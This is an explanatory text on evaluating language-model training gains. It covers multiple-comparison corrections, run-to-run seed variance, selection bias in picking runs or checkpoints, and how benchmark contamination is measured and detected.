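Papers on out-of-domain gains usually report results on several benchmarks, and their abstracts tend to stress the largest gain. If training has no effect, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of showing a significant difference. With six independent tests, the chance that at least one shows one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%.

Comparing several models also raises the chance of a false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. At least one of the six comparisons was significant in 19% of the simulations. The rate would be 26% if the comparisons were independent, but it is lower because they share models.

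The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For six tests, each p-value (the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good) must be below 0.0083. In Mandujano Reyes' simulation, this reduced the false alarm rate to 4.2%.

Holm's method gives the same protection but misses fewer real effects. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) describes how it sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the i-th of m with 0.05/(m − i + 1), stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The smallest must meet the full Bonferroni threshold, but the threshold rises slightly for each later one. The table applies both methods to results from *STRIDE* (2026), which compares a new reinforcement learning method with GRPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

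| Test | Gain over GRPO (points) | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMC'23 | 5.80 | < 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| MATH-500 | 2.97 | 0.004 | 0.0083 | 0.010 |
| OlympiadBench | 2.97 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.00 | 0.006 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 |
| AIME 2025 | 1.50 | 0.018 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| Minerva | 2.42 | 0.032 | 0.0083 | 0.05 |

Four of the six gains pass Bonferroni's correction and all six pass Holm's, but neither correction accounts for noise that the p-values leave out. A p-value of 0.018 for a 1.5-point gain implies a standard error of about 0.6 points. On 30 questions, that would require the standard deviation of the gains on individual questions to be only about 3.5 points, which is implausibly small. The p-value probably leaves out data noise, so it's weak evidence that the gain would appear on another exam.

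A correction also has to count every comparison the researchers made, including those they left out of the paper. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) ranked nine models by their published scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons, even if readers look only at the eight between adjacent models. After Holm's correction for all 36, three of those eight differences weren't significant. Readers usually can't tell how many comparisons a team made, which is a good reason for researchers to name their main benchmark before they start.

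For a claim about general capability, the overall pattern matters more than the best result. The table shows the gains from the reruns by Hochlehnert and colleagues, with standard errors calculated as before. These errors cover only prediction noise, and those for the last three tests are especially rough because they come from three runs per model.

| Test | DeepScaleR gain | Standard error | Open-RS3 gain | Standard error |
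|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | +8.3 | 2.6 | +1.0 | 2.1 |
| AIME 2025 | +8.0 | 2.1 | +2.4 | 2.6 |
| AMC'23 | +4.7 | 1.9 | −2.3 | 2.1 |
| MATH-500 | +2.9 | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| Minerva | +0.5 | 1.0 | −1.9 | 1.4 |
| OlympiadBench | +3.1 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 0.5 |

Open-RS3's score rose by 2.4 points on AIME 2025 but fell on four of the six tests, so a paper could truthfully report a gain by citing AIME 2025 alone. Wang suggests combining such results by dividing each gain by its standard error, adding up the results and dividing the sum by the square root of the number of tests. This gives −1.3 for Open-RS3, which is no evidence of improvement, and about 8 for DeepScaleR, which is too large for prediction noise to explain, although accounting for data noise would lower that figure. All six tests cover mathematics or closely related science, so even DeepScaleR's consistent gains aren't evidence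 of better performance in other fields.

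## Would a second training run show the same gain?

Testing a trained model on more questions, or collecting more answers to each one, makes its score more precise but doesn't show what would happen if the same training were run again. A second run with the same data and settings produces a different model, which may score higher or lower. The claim that puzzle training improves mathematics is about the training method, so supporting it requires knowing how much the final score varies from run to run. Researchers call this variation training-seed variance, after the seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator.

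In *When Correct Solutions Repeat*, Cao, Wen and Chen (2026) compare ordinary GRPO with their own method, Cue-GRPO. Ordinary GRPO gives every correct answer to a question the same advantage, so the most common way of solving it gets most of the credit. Cue-GRPO groups correct answers by the mathematical steps they contain and gives more credit to answers in small groups. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each method on 1,000 competition problems, then drew 256 answers to each of 90 AIME problems.

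In the main comparison, Cue-GRPO's pass@1 was 1.0 point higher than GRPO's. A bootstrap over the 90 problems gave an interval of 0.4 to 1.6 points, so the gain looked larger than chance. The researchers then repeated both training runs with two other seeds.

| Seed | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, Cue-GRPO | Difference | pass@256, GRPO | pass@256, Cue-GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 (main) | 7.6% | 8.6% | +1.0 | 47.8% | 52.2% | +4.4 |
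| 7 | 8.4% | 8.3% | −0.1 | 43.3% | 46.7% | +3.4 |
| 123 | 8.7% | 8.2% | −0.5 | 44.4% | 46.7% | +2.3 |

The pass@1 gain disappeared. The bootstrap interval may well have been accurate for the two models trained with seed 42, but it couldn't show that one method was better than the other. Most of the change came from GRPO, which happened to have its worst pass@1 in the main comparison.

The pass@256 gain is more convincing because it appeared all three times, and the method is meant to solve more problems over many attempts. The average gain is 3.4 points, with a 95% interval across training runs of 0.8 to 6.0. But the three gains were only four, three and two of the 90 problems. In the main comparison, Cue-GRPO solved eight problems that GRPO missed, but only 12 of its more than 2,000 attempts at those eight were correct. GRPO solved four that Cue-GRPO missed. Sampling the answers again could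 easily change those counts.

The same runs also bear on whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before. The starting model solved 39 of the 90 problems at least once. After ordinary GRPO, the model solved 43 with seed 42, 40 with seed 123 and 39 with seed 7. A team that trained only with seed 42 might have reported that the model could solve more problems after training, even though the number didn't increase with seed 7.

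### What changes from run to run

The training program shuffles the questions, so the model sees them in a different order in each run. If the recipe adds new parameters to the model, their starting values are usually random too.

Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation, because the model writes the answers it learns from. Suppose it has a 5% chance of solving a hard question and writes 16 answers. There is a 44% chance that all 16 are wrong and the model learns nothing from the question. Small early differences between runs can grow, because a model that gets a correct answer early becomes more likely to solve similar questions, which gives it more correct answers to learn from.

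Using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same result. The rounding differences that Yuan and colleagues measured in testing can also change a token during training, which can change the answer, its reward and the next update. Cao and colleagues trained GRPO again with seed 42 for a separate set of experiments. That run's pass@128 was 37.8%, compared with 41.7% in the main comparison. This 3.9-point gap is larger than Cue-GRPO's 3.0-point advantage at 128 attempts, though some of the gap may come from newly sampled test answers. The researchers rightly warn against comparing models across the two sets of experiments.

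Researchers who train agents to play games or control simulated robots ran into this problem years earlier. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' average results differed so much that they could have been mistaken for results from two different algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) showed that comparisons based on a few runs of Atari games could give misleading rankings. It recommended reporting intervals calculated across runs instead of average scores alone.

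### How many runs a small gain needs

To compare two recipes, researchers can estimate the number of runs each one needs:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / Δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the final score between runs of the same recipe, and Δ is the true difference between the recipes. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The factor of 2 is there because both recipes' scores vary between runs. To detect a 2-point gain, each recipe needs about 98 runs if σ is 5 points and about 4 if σ is 1 point.

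Both values of σ are realistic. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked answers so that it would reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed, and tested each model on the same questions at temperature 0. The scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. They varied this much even though the training was supervised, so the model wasn't learning from its own random answers. The researchers had already built five more sets of training data to improve accuracy, but every difference they had been trying to explain was smaller than the 7.7 points between their best and worst seeds.

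*DyJR* (2026) is a source for the lower value. It trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with four reinforcement learning methods, three times each. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.2 to 2.6 points on individual benchmarks, with a median of 1.2. Very little of this variation is prediction noise, because on five of the six benchmarks it averaged 256 answers per question.

Each of those runs took about 640 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor). At that rate, 98 runs of each of two recipes would take about 125,000 GPU-hours, while 4 runs of each would take about 5,000. A team that can do only a few runs is unlikely to confirm a 2-point gain unless its scores vary very little from run to run.

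Researchers need half as many runs of a recipe if they only want to know whether it beats its starting model, because the starting model doesn't change. To show that the content of the training mattered, they also need repeated runs of a control, such as training with random rewards.

Large gains need far fewer runs to confirm. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to use tools that diagnose problems in machine-learning projects. Its success rate rose from 35.6% to 69.2% on tasks similar to its training tasks, and from 31% to 48% on less similar ones. They tested the model ten times on each task, but didn't retrain it between tests. Even if σ were 5 points, a lucky training run would be very unlikely to produce a 34-point gain. But on the less similar tasks, the trained model beat Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash by only 2 points when both used the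 same tools, and that lead could easily vanish in a second training run.

### Why three runs give wide intervals

The formula assumes that researchers know σ, but three runs give only a rough estimate of it. The 95% interval for σ extends from about half the estimate to more than six times it. For the Greek study, that is 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting a 2-point gain could take anywhere from 21 to about 3,000 runs per recipe.

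When there are only a few runs, researchers replace 1.96 with a larger number from the t distribution to account for the uncertainty in σ. It is 4.30 for three paired differences, 2.78 for two recipes with three separate runs each, and 2.10 for two recipes with ten separate runs each. The earlier figure of four runs is therefore too low. With a t test, four runs per recipe have only about a 65% chance of detecting a 2-point gain when σ is 1, and five have about a 79% chance.

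Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report an interval of this kind in *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning*. Their method, VEP-RL, gives more weight to answers in which the model attends to the useful parts of an image. They trained Qwen3.5-9B three times with VEP-RL and three times with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, VEP-RL was ahead by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points. The mean gain is 3.15 points, with a standard error of 0.35. Multiplying the standard error by 4.30 gives an interval of 1.64 to 4.65 points, whereas 1.96 would have given 2.5 to 3.8. VEP-RL is very likely better than DAPO on these benchmarks, but three runs are too few to tell whether the advantage is nearer 2 points or 4.

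Xiao and colleagues paired the runs by seed, which doesn't help the way pairing two models by question does. A seed that is lucky for one method may not be lucky for another, because the two runs diverge once the updates differ. With seed 43, for example, DAPO got its worst score while VEP-RL tied for its best. Treating all six runs as independent would have given a narrower interval, about 2.4 to 3.9 points. Researchers should choose between these analyses before they see the results, or they will be tempted to report the more favorable one.

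### Why averages vary less

VEP-RL's average score on 14 benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points between runs, and DAPO's was about the same. If scores on different benchmarks vary independently, a lucky result on one tends to offset an unlucky result on another. Then, if each of m benchmarks has a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard deviation of σ/√m. For 14 benchmarks with a σ of 1 point, that is about 0.27 points. The same effect appears in *DyJR*, where the six-benchmark average varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points for the three methods with a reported figure.

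One low score moves an average more when the average covers fewer scores, as the weak run in the Greek study shows. That run scored 35.6% on logic questions, compared with 56.2% in the first run. The overall score averages three areas, so the drop in logic accounts for about 7 of the 7.5 points lost. In an average of 14 benchmarks, the same drop would have lowered the overall score by 1.5 points.

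Averaging helps much less when one fault affects every benchmark. In the weak Greek run, the model failed to answer in the requested format on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% in the other two runs. If a model makes that mistake on every benchmark, all its scores fall, and so does their average.

An average can also hide a real gain, since a 7-point improvement on one of 14 benchmarks raises the average by only half a point. That is acceptable if the claim is that the model improved in general, but not if the claim is that training on puzzles improves geometry. A team making the narrower claim has to rely on a single benchmark, which has a larger σ, and so needs more training runs.

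Some results vary much less between runs than accuracy does. In all three Greek runs, the models reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of their reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. A few runs may therefore be enough to show that training changes how a model writes, even if they are too few to show that the model answers more questions correctly.

### Which runs to repeat

Repeating only the new method doesn't show how much the baseline's score varies between runs. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, added a review step to GRPO that periodically returns to problems the model has already mastered. Their first run averaged 64.06% on eight image-and-text benchmarks, compared with 60.25% for ordinary GRPO. Three more runs of the new method averaged 64.18%, with a standard deviation of 0.03 points. That standard deviation probably understates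 the variation between runs, because scores on single benchmarks varied by as much as 1.2 points, and independent variation of that size would make the average vary by about 0.2 points.

But the GRPO score comes from a single run. The seven other training methods in the main comparison also beat it, with averages between 61.0% and 63.4%. Perhaps all of them are better than GRPO, or perhaps that GRPO run scored low by chance. Using two of the three extra runs to repeat GRPO would have helped show which.

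Researchers can sometimes vary the model or dataset instead of repeating a recipe exactly. Kirouane and Petrocheilos found one difference in accuracy that passed their check, a 6.9-point effect of adding a second phase of training. They estimated it from 15 separately trained models that differed in other ways, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' game training raised the average score of all six starting models they tried. If the training had no effect and the tests were fair, all six would move in the same direction only about 3% of the time. This approach also shows whether the recipe works in more than one setting, but it can't show how much of the difference between two starting models is due to luck.

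### Choosing the best run or checkpoint

A training run can produce many candidate models because the program saves checkpoints periodically, and a team may also try several seeds or settings. The best score among them is partly luck. If ten runs are equally good and their scores vary independently, the highest score is on average 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. With three runs, it is 0.85 standard deviations above. If a team compares its best run with a single run of the older method, this excess looks like an improvement.

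Picking the best of ten checkpoints from one run usually biases the result less than picking the best of ten separate runs, because the checkpoints share most of their training. *DyJR* used its six test benchmarks to choose a checkpoint, and acknowledges that this can make results look too good. In its main comparison the choice made no difference, because the last checkpoint was the best in every run. Cao and colleagues avoided the problem by testing every model at step 8,000. A team that wants to choose a checkpoint can use questions that aren't in the final test, as Lambert and colleagues did.

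Selection can also happen unintentionally. Cue-GRPO's main run had the largest gain of the three seeds on both pass@1 and pass@256. This could be chance, since one seed had to have the largest gain, but we would also expect it if researchers developed the method on one seed and kept the changes that raised its score. Some of those changes will help that run but not the next one. The paper's comparison of three reweighting strengths also used seed 42 and the same 90 problems, so it can't rule out this kind of selection.

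Publication adds another round of selection. Verma describes the published record as the small fraction of runs that worked. Suppose a recipe's true advantage is 2 points, the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, and each team trains three models per recipe. The standard error of the difference is then 4.1 points, so a gain must be about 8 points to count as significant. If only significant gains are published, every published gain will be at least four times the true advantage.

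Choosing the best of ten runs is reasonable for a developer who wants one good model to release. The developer should still measure that model on new questions, and anyone who wants to reproduce it should expect to pay for ten runs.

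## Had the model already seen the test?

A model can also improve on a benchmark because the questions, or close equivalents, were in its training data. Researchers call this contamination, and comparing a trained model with its starting model doesn't control for it. The starting model may have seen an answer in pre-training but rarely produce it, and later training may make the model produce it more often, even if that training data contains no test questions.

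### Copies, equivalents and practice on the format

An exact duplicate is a training item that contains a test question word for word, apart from formatting. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) defines a semantic duplicate as an item that is worded differently but is still enough to teach the solution. One of its examples comes from MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The test question is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contain a program that does this with different variable names and a different method.

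A model can also practise a benchmark's format without seeing any of its questions. If every question is a murder mystery built from the same template, a model trained on other mysteries from that template learns what kind of clue settles the case and how to lay out an answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2024) call this "training on the test task". It isn't cheating, and developers may do it deliberately, but it raises the score by more than it improves the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure.

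Memorizing a copy of a test question should help only with that question, while practice on the format may help with the whole benchmark. Neither should help much on a different benchmark of the same ability, so that benchmark can serve as a control. A real improvement should raise scores on both. Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow generalization if it reaches unseen questions from the same benchmark but not related benchmarks.

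### How clean training can raise a leaked score

Suppose a model half remembers a test answer, giving it in 40% of attempts and each of three wrong answers in 20%. Reinforcement learning on other problems tends to make a model give its most likely answers even more often. If the effect is like squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100%, the remembered answer rises to 57%. The model gains 17 points on this question without learning any mathematics or seeing the question again.

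Training can also teach the model to put its answers in a box, so the marking program counts remembered answers that it used to miss. Both effects are elicitation in a sense, but the training draws out a remembered answer rather than an ability to work it out.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* explains the gains from random rewards by GRPO's clipping, which lets training strengthen tokens that are already very likely. On MATH-500, correct answers tend to have a high probability before training, which the paper attributes to contamination. On new ten-step arithmetic problems, a typical probability is about 50%, so clipping limits rises and falls equally and random rewards have no consistent effect. Chen and colleagues' repeated runs cast doubt on the role of clipping, but the broader explanation only requires that training favour likely answers, whether or not clipping is the cause.

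### Completing half-hidden questions

To find out whether models had memorized the tests, the same researchers showed them only the beginning of each question and had them complete it. One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest word for word, "2^24 a perfect nth power?", and then correctly answered 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question about divisors.

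The table shows how often each model reproduced the rest of the question exactly after seeing the first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 questions, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On truncated questions from LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen scored 2% and Llama 1%. Skill at mathematics isn't enough to solve a problem when the last 40% of the question is missing, except by luck or when the missing part is easy to guess.

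When shown the first 80% of each question, all three models correctly completed the text of between 10% and 17% of the questions in AIME 2025, an exam held after their release. The last few words of a question are often predictable, so results with only 60% or 40% of the text shown are better evidence of memorization. Given the first 40% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still completed 39.2% of those in MATH-500.

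In a similar audit by Tu and colleagues, three Qwen models given 80% of each question answered 58% to 60% of MATH-500 correctly but no more than 3.3% of AIME 2025. To check whether Qwen models are simply better at completing questions, they used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Qwen2.5-32B completed 23.1% of those exactly, a Llama 3 model 19.9%, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B 12.5%. So a general ability to complete text doesn't explain the results in mathematics.

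Together, the two audits leave little doubt that these Qwen models saw much of MATH-500 in training, but they don't show how much of any later gain comes from recall. A useful next step is to compare gains on the questions a starting model can complete with gains on equally difficult questions it can't. If recall explains the gain, the questions the model can complete should account for most of it.

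### Arithmetic that no model had seen

*Reasoning or Memorization?* also tests the explanation on new problems. A program combined whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, into random calculations of 1 to 20 steps. The benchmark, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems of each length. The researchers generated them after Qwen2.5's release, so the model couldn't have memorized them.

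The answers often run to many decimal places, and a yes-or-no reward would almost never reward the model. The researchers therefore gave partial credit for an answer a when the true answer is b:

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

(The paper adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero.) If the true answer is 100, an answer of 99.5 scores about 0.75 and an answer of 90 scores 0.45.

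They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and tested it on 300 others, then did the same with ten-step problems. Only the correct reward produced steady gains, and the model trained with it had a higher average reward than the starting model's best of 16 attempts. Random and wrong rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded on the ten-step problems. The paper attributes these small gains to learning the format. Rewarding the worst answers made performance collapse.

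This is good evidence that correct rewards can improve a model when it has nothing to recall, and evidence against the idea that Qwen is so good at mathematics that any reward will help it. But the experiment doesn't prove that contamination caused the random-reward gains on MATH-500, because the two tasks differ in other ways besides novelty. Long calculations require little choice of method, while Shao and colleagues traced much of the MATH-500 gain to a choice between code and ordinary language. The calculation task also used a different, partial-credit reward.

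New competition problems would make a better comparison. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025 come closest to that, and they show a clear lead for the correct reward and mixed effects for the other rewards. This fits the contamination explanation, but AIME is also much harder than MATH-500, and better habits may help less on problems a model can't solve anyway.

### Looking for recall inside the model

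If random or wrong rewards make a model recall answers, there may be signs of this inside the model. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after Shao and colleagues' training. They first measured perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a model to predict. During 150 steps of training with incorrect rewards, the perplexity of MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the full text, including the questions, rose. In a Llama model, both rose. Qwen apparently got better at producing the answers but worse at predicting the questions, which would be odd if it were learning to reason.

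A language model processes each token in a series of layers. Yan and colleagues swapped internal signals between the two versions and identified layers 18 to 20 as the likely trigger for recall. When they restored the original parameters in part of those layers, accuracy fell from 98% to 86% on the MATH-500 questions they considered leaked, but stayed the same on LiveMathBench questions.

However, they classified a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. Better reasoning or formatting would also turn wrong answers into right ones. The starting model scored 78% on the MATH-500 questions in this test, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires it to have got them wrong. Their other main "contaminated" benchmark was Minerva, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only 1 of its 272 questions when given the first 60% of each.

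Their last experiment is more informative about how much recall matters. They trained a detector for signs of recall and weakened the relevant neurons only when it flagged a question. It flagged 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that the model had newly got right, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. The detector flagged none of the 130 questions in AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. So some of the gain probably depended on recall. The true share may be larger than 19 in 128, because the intervention only weakened the neurons, but this result is far from showing that recall explains nearly all of the gain.

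Yan and colleagues found similar patterns in other Qwen models, but not in Llama or OLMo 2. Their results may therefore be weak evidence about models with less contaminated pre-training data.

### Equivalents that filters miss

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of its post-training data and a 1% sample of its pre-training data. They used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to find the training items closest to each test question. They then used a language model to check whether each of these items was a semantic duplicate of the question.

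They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in a test set from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and for every problem in MBPP. They also ran the filters developers use to remove test questions from training data. These filters mostly look for shared strings of text. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Together, they removed 10.9% for Codeforces and 0.6% for MBPP.

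Spiesberger and colleagues call their rates lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some real duplicates. But the judge also accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a hand-labelled sample. With 100 candidates per problem, a false-positive rate of 1% would give 63% of problems at least one false duplicate, if the errors were independent. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many errors, but 76% could still be too high. The MBPP result is more reliable because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, far too many to be mistakes.

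To measure the effect on scores, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies or equivalents of half the questions in a benchmark, then tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers. The table shows results for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. The control was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles.

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, duplicated half | MuSR, other half | TrueDetective |
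|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| Semantic duplicates | 86–88% | 86–88% | 28–30% |
| Similar texts that aren't duplicates | – | 65–69% | 25–27% |

Even training on exact copies of questions from one half of MuSR raised scores on the other half as much as on the first. The model can't have been relying on memorized answers, so it must have learned how to solve that kind of story problem. The gain seems to come more from practice with the format than from leaked answers.

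The effect of duplicates varied between benchmarks. On MBPP, exact duplicates raised scores by 16.6 points on the copied half and 2.4 on the other half. Semantic duplicates raised them by 8.7 and 7.2 points, respectively. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, exact duplicates helped, but semantic duplicates made little difference or lowered the score.

The researchers then tested a more realistic rate of duplication. From their MBPP results, they estimated that 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question, so they added duplicates of 125 MuSR questions to ordinary fine-tuning data at that rate. After ten passes through the data, three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 questions than they did when fine-tuned on clean data.

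But duplicating all 125 questions at that rate made one in 20 training examples a MuSR-style problem. Olmo 3's real post-training data contain no MuSR duplicates, and the researchers found none in the pre-training sample either. The experiment therefore shows what could happen if MuSR were duplicated as heavily as MBPP, not that published MuSR scores are 10 points too high. For Olmo 3, part of the gap also arose because the clean version's score fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten.

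The controls are the weakest part of the study, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. The control for ZebraLogic was a set of science questions, which has little to do with logic puzzles. HumanEval, the control for MBPP, rose from 55.3% to 67.0% after training on semantic duplicates. That is more than the gain on MBPP itself and looks like transfer, at least between two sets of short Python problems. The study shows convincingly that training on equivalents raises scores on unseen questions from the same benchmark, but its evidence that the gains don't extend to other benchmarks is much weaker.

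The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic's test set in a dataset for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage. The Olmo team has since fixed this leak. If a team had trained a model on that dataset and reported a gain on ZebraLogic as better logical reasoning, many of the test questions would have been in the model's training data. Maniparambil and colleagues' puzzle experiment avoided the leak because it used an Olmo model from before that stage.

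### Contaminating models on purpose

Researchers can measure the effect of a leak by training two versions of a model that differ only in whether they saw the test. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, did this with four Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They continued each model's pre-training on 25 billion tokens, and in one version the first 2 billion included five copies of the test questions from GSM8K and MBPP. They then gave both versions the same clean post-training, using either supervised fine-tuning or GRPO.

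The contaminated version's advantage jumped when it was trained on the test questions but had nearly vanished by the end of pre-training. Clean post-training brought the advantage back, and in almost every case the contaminated version then scored more than 2 points higher than the clean one on the leaked tests. The largest gap was about 4 points. A team that checked only the starting model for inflated scores could therefore find none and still report a gain that came partly from a leak.

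After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated version did better only on the leaked tests. After GRPO, it also did somewhat better on two other tests, GSMPlus and HumanEval. The difference between the leaked and unleaked mathematics tests shrank as the GRPO models got larger. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that reinforcement learning turned some of the leaked material into more general skill.

GSMPlus isn't really a clean test because it consists of edited GSM8K questions, many of which may have semantic duplicates in the leaked data by Spiesberger and colleagues' definition. HumanEval is a better control, but semantic duplicates of MBPP also raised its score in their experiment. The gaps are also small. If two models score around 60% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, the paper's unpaired 95% interval for the difference is about ±3.7 points, and it doesn't include variance between training seeds.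 The pattern is more credible than any single gap because the results agree across models.

If the GRPO result holds up, it weakens the case for treating gains on leaked tests as recall and gains on clean tests as reasoning. A model may get better at unseen problems partly through training on leaked ones. A gain on a leaked test can also be mostly genuine. In this experiment the leak added at most about 4 points, so a much larger gain would need another explanation, at least for small models trained on five copies of the leaked problems.

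When the leak happens also matters. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) added half of the questions from six tests to different stages of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's post-training. In the supervised stage, the leaked questions came with answers written by a stronger model.

| Supervised stage | Reinforcement learning stage | Average score |
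|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 38.4% |
| Clean | Clean | 40.5% |
| Clean | Includes test questions | 39.7% |
| Includes test questions | None | 47.2% |
| Includes test questions | Clean | 45.6% |

Leaked questions raised the average by 8.8 points when they were included in the supervised stage, but added nothing in the reinforcement learning stage. This makes sense because a reward carries much less information than a worked answer. The reinforcement learning was brief, though, and longer training on the same questions could have a larger effect. A Llama model given leaked questions during reinforcement learning finished 2.2 points ahead of the version trained without them, but that may just be variation between runs.

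For claims about narrow reinforcement learning, this suggests looking closely at the starting model and any worked solutions it was trained on before the reinforcement learning. Keeping test questions out of the puzzle dataset isn't enough if the model was already trained to imitate answers to them.

### Auditing a reported gain

The easiest check is to compare dates. If a test came out after the developers had collected all the training data, the data can't include it. This covers the worked answers and reinforcement learning problems as well as the pre-training text. Developers don't always publish when they collected the data, and a new exam can still resemble old questions. Comparing gains on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 is a useful start, but the exams are small and may differ in difficulty.

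Public tests become less useful as they age. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI declared this benchmark of software faults no longer useful. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. These two flaws may make each other worse, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that wrongly rejects other correct fixes. Some of the Qwen team's 3.4-point gain on this benchmark after training on environment prediction could therefore come from recall.

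The next check is to search the training data for strings of text that also appear in the test. GPT-3's developers looked for shared runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's developers looked for shared strings of 50 characters. This works well for finding exact copies, but only if the team searches every dataset, as the ZebraLogic leak shows. It misses most paraphrases and translations, and outsiders can't do it when the data are private.

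An embedding search can find equivalents with different wording. In the Olmo data, 60% to 85% of pairs with a similarity score above 0.8 were duplicates, while the rate was close to zero at the lowest scores that Spiesberger and colleagues examined. A high score doesn't prove that a pair is a duplicate, so someone has to read a sample of the matches, including some that the judging model rejected. When Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand, they found that the judge had missed 30% of the Codeforces pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. An embedding search also misses duplicates that rank too low to reach the judge, and it can't show whether a duplicate affected the test score.

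If the training data are private, testers can use completion probes, which show a model part of a test question and check whether it can produce the rest. They should probe both the starting model and the trained model, vary how much of each question they show, and include a test that is too new to have leaked. A high completion rate is strong evidence of a leak, but a low rate doesn't rule out a leak. The model may have learned the answer without being able to reproduce the question, or it may have been trained on a paraphrase. Tu and colleagues therefore recommend combining these probes with text searches and at least one test that shows no sign of memorization.

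### Detecting leaks after reinforcement learning

Other detectors examine a model for signs that it was trained on a question or its answer. Researchers often report a detector's accuracy as an AUC, the chance that the detector ranks a random leaked question above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5. Most detectors rely on the fact that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning raise the probability a model assigns to its training text.

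Reinforcement learning can hide the signs of contamination. Wang and colleagues tested ten detectors on a model that had seen test questions in supervised fine-tuning. The AUC of one simple detector, based on the probability the model assigns to its own answers, fell from 0.75 to 0.61 after 64 steps of GRPO on clean data. Longer training brought similar detectors close to 0.5, which is chance level. After clean GRPO, the contaminated model still scored 5 points higher than a clean model with the same training. When the researchers removed clipping from GRPO, the detector's AUC hardly fell, so clipping seems to be the main cause of the drop.

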